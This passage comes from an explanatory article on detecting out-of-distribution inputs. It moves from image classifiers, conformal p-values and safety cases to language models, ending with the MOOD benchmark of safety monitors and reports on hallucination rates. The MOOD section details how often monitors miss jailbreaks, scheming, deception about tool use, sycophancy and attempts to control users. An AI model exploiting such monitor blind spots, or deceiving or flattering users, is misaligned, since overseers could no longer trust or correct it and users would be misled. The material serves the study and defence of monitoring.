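| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
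| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis score was better on two of the three sets of illegal images and worse on all the legal ones. Jaeger and colleagues left misclassified in-distribution images out of the new-class rows, where they would have counted against the OOD detectors. Across all the datasets, no method from the literature beat the softmax scores over the whole range of failures. OOD methods were best mainly when the new classes looked very different from the old ones.

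Rounding can also weaken the softmax score. When a network is very confident, the usual 32-bit precision may round many different probabilities to exactly 1, so those inputs can no longer be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this reduced the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.949 to 0.859. Storing the logits with 64 bits before applying softmax fixes the problem.

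The comparison included only a few OOD detectors, most of them old. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested many more in 2025 and reached a similar conclusion. Simple scores based on probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

The two kinds of score can also be combined. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, start from the fact that the largest softmax probability is a single number. A small change to an image's features can affect it in only one direction. For one transformer with 768 features, that leaves 767 directions in which a small change has almost no effect on the score. Their detector, CANARY, uses some of this neglected information:

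1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most.
2. In the directions that remain, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the softmax probability into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
4. It combines the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ID data.

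CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images with five networks. Each test measured how far AURC was above the lowest value possible for that network. Feature scores alone usually did worse than softmax. Most of what they measured, such as how well an image fits its class, was already in the softmax probability.

The improvements were often small. Two versions of the same transformer gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points in AUROC, and the version whose softmax score was worse to begin with gained more. The benefit can therefore be predicted from ordinary validation data. But the study was about predicting mistakes on images that have a correct label, so it doesn't show how well CANARY would reject aeroplanes.

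### When no answer is right

Guérin and colleagues' argument is weakest for illegal inputs. A cat-or-dog classifier can't be right about an aeroplane, so rejecting the aeroplane never loses a correct answer. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and in their tests with new classes, every prediction the perfect detector discarded was wrong. For these inputs, novelty is itself a reason to abstain, however confident the classifier is. Confidence scores can't replace a check for novelty because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues, they reflect doubt about which known label fits.

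A system that receives both kinds of input needs both kinds of evidence. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several ways of formulating the problem lead to the same class of optimal strategies, which trade off catching misclassified inputs against separating ID from OOD inputs. Chow's rule shows why. Let e(x) now be the chance that the classifier is wrong if x is legal, and let r(x) be the odds that x is illegal. The overall chance of a wrong answer is (e(x) + r(x)) / (1 + r(x)), so the system should abstain when

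e(x) + (1 − a/c) · r(x) > a/c.

With the earlier costs of £10 and £1, the left-hand side is e(x) + 0.9 r(x) and the threshold is 0.1. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Photo | e(x) | r(x) | e(x) + 0.9 r(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | Answer |
| Hairless cat | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | Answer |
| Blurry pet | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | Abstain |
| Aeroplane that looks like a cat to the classifier | 0.01 | 50 | 45 | Abstain |

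A system that used only e(x) would label the aeroplane "cat", and one that used only r(x) would guess a label for the blurry pet. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that reusing a method from either field may be inadequate, and constructs estimators for the combined problem. The harder quantity to estimate is r(x), because it depends on how common illegal inputs are and what they look like.

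### One real alarm in eight

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 photos uploaded to an app are illegal, and the app's detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. The detector rejects 700 of the 1,000 illegal photos and 4,950 of the 99,000 legal ones, so about one in eight of its 5,650 alarms is correct.

The next table gives the same calculation for other shares of illegal uploads. The last column shows how many times worse than an abstention a wrong answer must be before the detector does more good than harm. This ignores any mistakes on legal photos that the detector happens to prevent.

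| Illegal uploads | Caught | Missed | Legal photos rejected | Real alarms | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 30 | 4,995 | 1.4% | 72 abstentions |
| 1% | 700 | 300 | 4,950 | 12% | 8 abstentions |
| 10% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 61% | 1.6 abstentions |

If an error costs £10 and a withheld prediction costs £1, the detector is worth using in the second row, where it prevents £7,000 of errors at a cost of £5,650. In the first row, the same detector, with the same AUROC and FPR95, prevents only £700 of errors at a cost of £5,065.

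One in eight is an average over all the alarms. Photos that barely exceed the threshold are usually less likely to be illegal than photos far above it, so even in the second row the app might save money with a stricter definition of "unusual". Fewer alarms would also save reviewers' time. If a person needs 30 seconds per alarm, 5,650 alarms take 47 hours, mostly spent looking at cats and dogs. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that too many false alarms make people stop trusting the system.

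### Conformal p-values

A developer can at least control the false-alarm rate. The standard tool is the conformal p-value, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse in detail. The developer sets aside n ID inputs that played no part in training the detector, called the calibration set, and computes their scores. If higher scores mean more unusual inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

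(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1).

Suppose 19 of 999 calibration photos score at least as high as a new photo. The new photo's p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. A detector that rejects every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less would reject it.

This detector has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If the new photo comes from the same source as the calibration photos, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The p-value is 0.05 or less only if the score ranks in the top 50, which happens 5% of the time (ties can only make it rarer). This holds for any network, any score and any shape of distribution.

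The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. With 999 calibration photos, the true false-alarm rate is usually between 3.7% and 6.4%, and it exceeds 5% for almost half of all calibration sets. With 99 photos, the range is about 1.7% to 10%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier work on OOD detection for offering only the average guarantee.

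A lower cut-off gives a stronger guarantee. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration photos, a target of 5% and a probability of 90%, the cut-off is about 0.041 instead of 0.05. Bates and colleagues instead adjust the p-values so that the guarantee covers all cut-offs at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) compares several such adjustments and finds that one based on simulation gives the tightest bounds among those with exact guarantees. All of these methods make the detector reject fewer inputs, so it also misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

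Conformal p-values don't limit how many illegal inputs a detector misses. A detector that gives every photo a random score satisfies the 5% guarantee on false alarms but misses 95% of aeroplanes. The guarantee also requires that legal inputs keep coming from the same source as the calibration data. If users start to upload night-time photos, the detector may reject most of them.

Developers who care more about the share of alarms that are false can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share α of the rejected inputs are ID, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

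In the app, suppose the developer wants at most 20% of alarms to be false. With 999 calibration photos, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure raises no alarms at that level unless at least 500 of the 100,000 uploads score higher than every calibration photo. About 99 of those 500, or roughly 20%, would be legal, so about 400 of the 1,000 illegal photos would also have to score that high. A weak detector may therefore produce no alarms. A strong one can do very well. In a demonstration on space-shuttle measurements, Hennhöfer and colleagues set α to 20%, and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies with 18% false alarms.

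### Conservative classifiers

Conformal p-values use only the training source. If the developer can also predict what users will send, the system can limit the damage from errors directly. Jessica Taylor's proposal for a conservative classifier does this by answering some inputs only part of the time. Let p(x) be the probability of an input under the training distribution and q(x) its predicted probability after deployment. The system uses the classifier's answer with probability

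w(x) = min(1, d · p(x)/q(x))

and abstains otherwise. The constant d sets how cautious it is. An input that is much more common in deployment than in training rarely gets an answer, and an input that training could never have produced gets none.

The expected cost of errors after deployment is the sum of q(x) · w(x) · cost(x) over all inputs. Since q(x) · w(x) is at most d · p(x), this sum is at most d times the average cost of errors on the training source. The change-of-measure inequality uses the same reasoning, but its largest ratio M depends on the two distributions, whereas the developer chooses d. Adding the cost of abstaining gives an upper bound on the total cost, and the best d minimises this bound.

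In the earlier example, night-time photos make up 2% of the training source but 40% of uploads. The classifier's error rate on the training source is 1%, an error costs £10 and an abstention costs £1.

| Policy | Daytime photos answered | Night-time photos answered | Highest expected cost of errors per upload | Cost of abstaining per upload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 100% | £2.00 | £0 | £2.00 |
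| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | £0 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Conservative, d = 1 | 100% | 5% | £0.10 | £0.38 | £0.48 |
| Conservative, d = 0.61 | 100% | 3% | £0.06 | £0.39 | £0.45 |

The policy in the last row has the lowest possible ceiling. It answers a random 3% of night-time photos. At that rate, errors concentrated on night-time photos would cause no more total loss than errors concentrated on daytime ones, so these answers don't raise the ceiling.

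The rule withholds many correct answers if the classifier does much better than the worst case. A classifier might label night-time photos well, and the rule would still withhold 97% of its answers on them. The rule also needs accurate values of p(x) and q(x), which density models often fail to provide for images. It also responds to differences irrelevant to the task. If each photo carries a timestamp, every new photo has a later one than any training photo, so p(x) is zero and the system never answers. PQ learning uses unlabelled inputs from deployment instead of these probabilities.

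### The detector in a safety case

Developers of cars, aircraft and medical robots usually have to justify such choices in a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews where OOD detectors fit into a safety case.

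A system's operational design domain describes the conditions it is meant for, such as types of road, levels of rain and maximum wind speed. Its safety claims hold only inside this domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, so the car should stop relying on the recogniser when it meets one. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may hardly appear in the training data, and the correct response is to collect more data. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign properly even though it is in the training data. An OOD detector may flag the first two signs and still accept the third.

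Before deployment, detectors can reveal gaps in the training data or in the description of the domain. During operation, they check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. Hodge and colleagues want the specification to state measurable targets, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". They also warn against treating such a figure as proof of safety, since a monitor that works 99% of the time may still allow serious accidents in the remaining 1%.

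An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous either. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should carry on as normal under a black one, but a general-purpose detector may well raise an alarm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, found in experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, that harmless and potentially harmful unfamiliar situations were hard to tell apart. They propose that developers take five steps:

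1. Define the operational design domain.
2. Work out how unfamiliar events could show up in the task.
3. Choose a detector for those kinds of event.
4. Set its threshold according to the safety requirements.
5. Design a fallback that takes control when the detector raises an alarm.

The fallback can be as simple as a photo app asking for another picture. Other systems hand control to a person or continue with reduced performance, as when a car slows down. The fallback has to be safe in the conditions that caused the alarm. A person who takes over a car needs enough time to understand the situation, and an emergency manoeuvre that depends on the same dazzled camera may be no safer than the original plan.

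Haider and colleagues describe an earlier design in which a monitor decides whether the learned model or a safe fallback is in control. Whenever the monitor misses a dangerous input, the learned model stays in control, so the safety case needs evidence about the miss rate, and conformal p-values provide no guarantee about that rate. The design's proponents therefore seem too optimistic when they claim that only the recovery system needs certification, and not the learned model.

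False alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. If a single alarm were enough to trigger the fallback, a car that processes ten images a second with a false-alarm rate of 5% would trigger it every two seconds on average. Developers can require several alarms in a row, but this delays the response to a real one. The detector also has to finish in time, and Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, let alone worst-case times.

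Falling back doesn't resolve alarms caused by a lasting change in the inputs. If a city changes its road layout, for example, the detector may keep raising alarms at the same junction. The developers then have to collect new data, retrain both the network and the detector, and revise the safety case.

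## What is an out-of-distribution input for a language model, and can it be detected?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A chat assistant uses these probabilities to write its answers one token at a time. Unlike the cat-or-dog classifier, it can return something like an error value, because it can write "I don't know" or "that question has a false premise". It can therefore abstain without any extra component, but it isn't guaranteed to do so at the right times.

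Illegal inputs are also harder to define for a language model. Developers want an assistant to handle most subjects, in many languages, so they reject few inputs outright. They worry more about unusual conversations in which the assistant gives a harmful or dishonest answer and no safeguard reacts.

### Out of which distribution?

Almost every long prompt is new. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of 100 trillion tokens would contain at most 10^14 of them. But a new prompt isn't automatically OOD, any more than a new photo of a cat is, because being OOD depends on the input's source. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses text from so many sources that it is hard to name a kind of text they never produce. Developers also often don't disclose their sources.

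Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI safety, have doubted that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has a clear meaning for language models. A classifier whose only labels are dog breeds has no right answer for a cat, but a language model can usually handle text that nobody has written before. If a user defines a "plimmet" as a hollow glass cube full of honey and asks what happens when it rolls down the stairs, the model can give a sensible reply about broken glass and a sticky carpet. One could measure the probability the model assigns to a prompt, but this looks circular, because the OOD inputs would then be the ones that the model predicts badly.

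Another suggestion from the forum is to call an input OOD if it is unusual in a way that can lead to unreasonable answers. This ties the definition to failure, which would make it difficult to ask how often a model handles OOD inputs correctly.

The term "out-of-distribution" is clear if one names the training set. An assistant usually has at least two training sets, the pretraining text and a much smaller collection of example conversations used to fine-tune it to follow instructions. Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model with its own training set that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. A friendly conversation in Swahili may be in-distribution for the pretraining text, which probably includes some Swahili, but out-of-distribution for a safety classifier trained only on English conversations.

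*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. Its reward model, which scores how good a response is, had to pick the better of two summaries of a text. The study treated English as ID, and French, Spanish and German translations as OOD. The model's choices matched people's 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% when only the original text was translated, and 65.7% when only the summaries were translated. LeVine and colleagues suspect that the drop was small because pretraining had covered many languages. If so, the translations were OOD relative to the data used to train the reward model, but not relative to the pretraining data.

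LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the translations with a version of the energy score. AUROC was 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.63 for translated texts. The score depends only on how highly the model rates the two summaries, so two bad summaries in English would look unusual too. They avoided scores that measure distance from the training data because developers of reward models don't always release that data.

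### Perplexity

A language model is already a density model for text, so the obvious score is the probability it gives to a prompt. Long texts always have tiny probabilities, so researchers use an average per token, called perplexity. For tokens t₁, …, t_n,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 2 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a fair coin flip. High perplexity suggests an OOD input.

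The average can hide a short anomaly in a long text. This table shows four invented conversations.

| Conversation | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Every token has a probability of 0.5 | 200 | 2.0 |
| The same, but five tokens have a probability of 0.001 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Slightly less predictable wording, every token at 0.4 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Fifteen tokens at 0.5 and five at 0.001 | 20 | 9.5 |

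Five very surprising tokens raise the perplexity of a 200-token conversation less than a slightly richer vocabulary does. A detector with a threshold of 2.4 would accept the anomaly and reject the harmless conversation in the third row. Scoring each conversation by its most surprising token instead of the average would catch the anomaly, but would also flag every rare surname.

Perplexity can also be low for a strange input, just as density models can assign high likelihood to images of a single colour. A prompt that repeats one word a thousand times is very strange, but after a few repetitions the model can easily predict the next one, so the perplexity is low.

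### Distances between activations

The Mahalanobis distance also works on a language model's activations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) used a distance of this kind to detect strange or harmful requests, and found that layers near the middle of the network worked best.

A language model computes a separate list of activations for every token, so the developer has to choose which list to use, or combine them. In most chat models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole conversation.

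### Seven unfamiliar kinds of failure

Testing these scores requires inputs that are definitely OOD. This is difficult to ensure with a commercial safety classifier, because its developers have already trained it on a vast range of failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, get around this by training their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of about 85,000 conversations with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and it leaves out seven kinds of failure:

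- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- two kinds of deception about the use of software tools
- insecure code
- scheming
- extreme sycophancy, or flattering users at the expense of the truth
- attempts to control the user

In the last three, the prompts are of the same kind as in training and only the assistant's response is unusual. To check whether the excluded failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of it. The model usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

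The failures are OOD only for the safety classifier. The underlying model's pretraining text may well contain examples of all seven. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because a classifier learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training.

The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Feng and colleagues turned it into a safety classifier and added two detectors. One measures perplexity with a copy of the model that they fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other fits a single Gaussian to the classifier's last-layer activations on those conversations, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation. The combined score is

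classifier score + λ · detector score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of unsafe ID conversations caught, so no OOD data influenced the weight. They then set each threshold so that 1% of safe ID conversations raised an alarm. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that each combination caught.

| Unsafe conversations | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
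|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception, missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Tool deception, hidden use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
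| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8% for the classifier alone and 45.7% with both detectors. Those averages include the ID conversations in the top row, so they are too high as estimates for unfamiliar failures. Without that row, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. Either way, the detectors add about the same amount, seven or eight percentage points.

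The classifier caught fewer than one in three unsafe conversations of unfamiliar kinds, though a developer who tested it only on in-distribution conversations would have expected it to catch nine in ten. It caught almost none of the tool deception or insecure code, and the detectors hardly helped with those.

This is partly because perplexity averages over tokens. A sycophantic answer contains many flattering, low-probability words, so its perplexity is high. Deception about a tool may involve only a few odd tokens in a long, otherwise ordinary conversation, as in the second row of the perplexity table.

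To understand the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger classifier. The in-distribution conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near this line, so the Mahalanobis distance added little to what the classifier already measured. Conversations with tool deception or insecure code lay further from the line, and the detector gave its largest relative improvement on these, though from a baseline near zero.

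Using an ensemble didn't improve detection. Feng and colleagues trained five classifiers and used the maximum of their scores, which should be high if even one classifier detects a problem. This caught an average of 29.5% of the unfamiliar failures, slightly less than a single classifier caught. The classifiers' scores were highly correlated, so they mostly missed the same conversations.

Feng and colleagues also asked a general instruction-following model to rate each conversation against written rules and state how certain it was. The ratings alone caught 13.6% of the unfamiliar failures with Gemma 2 9B and 0% with the other five models tested. Safe conversations occasionally received very bad ratings, so keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold so extreme that few unsafe conversations reached it. Adding the stated certainty to the safety classifier was more useful, raising the classifier's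 average from 31.3% to 34.0%.

### How robust is the improvement?

The Mahalanobis detector's benefit depends on which activations it uses. Feng and colleagues compared six options, combining the tokens in three ways for both the original model and the trained classifier. By their averages, the classifier alone reached 38.8%, five of the options reached between 39.3% and 40.6%, and the last token of the trained classifier reached 44.8%. They made this comparison on the OOD test sets, so the best option may look a little better than it would on new failures. But there was also reason to expect that option to do best, since training had optimised the last token's activations for separating safe from unsafe conversations.

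How much the detectors add also depends on the tolerated false-alarm rate. In Feng and colleagues' results, adding both detectors to the classifier raised the average from 33.7% to 35.5% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 50.2% at a rate of 2%. A service with a million safe conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day at 1%, so its operators might well choose a stricter threshold, where the detectors add less. Differences of a point or two between methods are weak evidence, because two tables in the paper differ by up to 1.7 points for the same setting.

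Adding detectors can help as much as using a much larger classifier. With Qwen2.5, another family of open models, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors caught an average of 29.9% of the unfamiliar failures, while a classifier with 32 billion parameters and no detectors caught 28.5%. In the Gemma family, however, adding both detectors to the largest model raised the average only from 32.9% to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained that model with unsuitable settings, because it also did worse than the nine-billion-parameter model when both models had detectors.

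A developer might prefer to train the classifier on more kinds of failure instead of using a detector. To test this approach, Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the seventh. Some kinds resemble each other, so training on one sort of tool deception helps with the other. For a fair comparison, they also trained six separate classifiers, each with one extra kind, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six caught it.

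For the smallest Gemma model, a single classifier trained on all six kinds of failure detected 70% of scheming conversations, while separate classifiers detected 36%. For sycophancy, the single classifier detected 43% and the separate ones 50%. Broader training can improve detection of a new kind of failure, but it doesn't always. Commercial classifiers are trained on far more kinds of failure, so the benchmark's percentages don't estimate how much those classifiers miss.

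### Harmless conversations in Swahili

An OOD detector should also react to unfamiliar conversations that are harmless. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and counted how many raised an alarm at the thresholds from the main experiment.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili conversations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
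| With stated certainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both detectors | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis combination still had a false-alarm rate of 1% on English conversations from the training source. Swahili is OOD for this classifier, so the detector correctly flagged almost all the Swahili conversations. But blocking every flagged conversation would have made the assistant nearly unusable for Swahili speakers.

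Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. Its false-alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it caught as many unsafe conversations as before. This fix needs little data, but somebody has to notice the problem and confirm that the added conversations are harmless. The test also contained no unsafe Swahili conversations. The modified detector may fail to flag those too, and then only the classifier, which was trained on English, could catch them.

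Adding perplexity or the stated certainty gives a smaller improvement but far fewer false alarms on Swahili. The best combination depends on how many legal but unfamiliar conversations users start, including those in Swahili.

### Guessing

A language model can also fail on ordinary questions. A question about an obscure tax rule looks much like one about a well-known rule, but the model may have learned only one of the answers. Abstention then depends on whether the model itself responds with "I don't know".

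*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds as much to a model's score as a wrong answer subtracts. Admitting uncertainty leaves the score unchanged (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). Scores range from −100 to 100.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. It resembles a detector's miss rate, since it is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model guessed. Neither rate counts false alarms, so a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

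Leading models differ a lot on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives 15% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate among leading models.

A model with lower accuracy can score higher if it guesses less. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46. The scoring rule implies that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions and declined to answer about 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54. Its accuracy was at most 68%, so it was wrong on at most 14% of the questions.

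Under this scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. By Chow's rule, someone who loses much more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one may be better off with a model that declines more often, even if it scores lower on this test.

### Right once, wrong the next time

Assistants usually choose their tokens partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on questions people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants.

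On a single attempt, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When one success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100%. When they had to succeed consistently, over repeated attempts and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of this gap arises because the chance of at least one error grows with repeated attempts. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Models also fail more often on these questions than on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. But a company using a model to process thousands of similar documents needs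 consistent success, so the strict score is closer to what it will experience.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

An OOD detector that scores only the input can't reliably catch these errors. If a model answers the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, the detector gives the question the same score on both days, so it must accept both answers or reject both. Asking the model several times and comparing the answers would reveal some of the inconsistency, but it would take several times as much computation and would miss any mistake the model makes every time.
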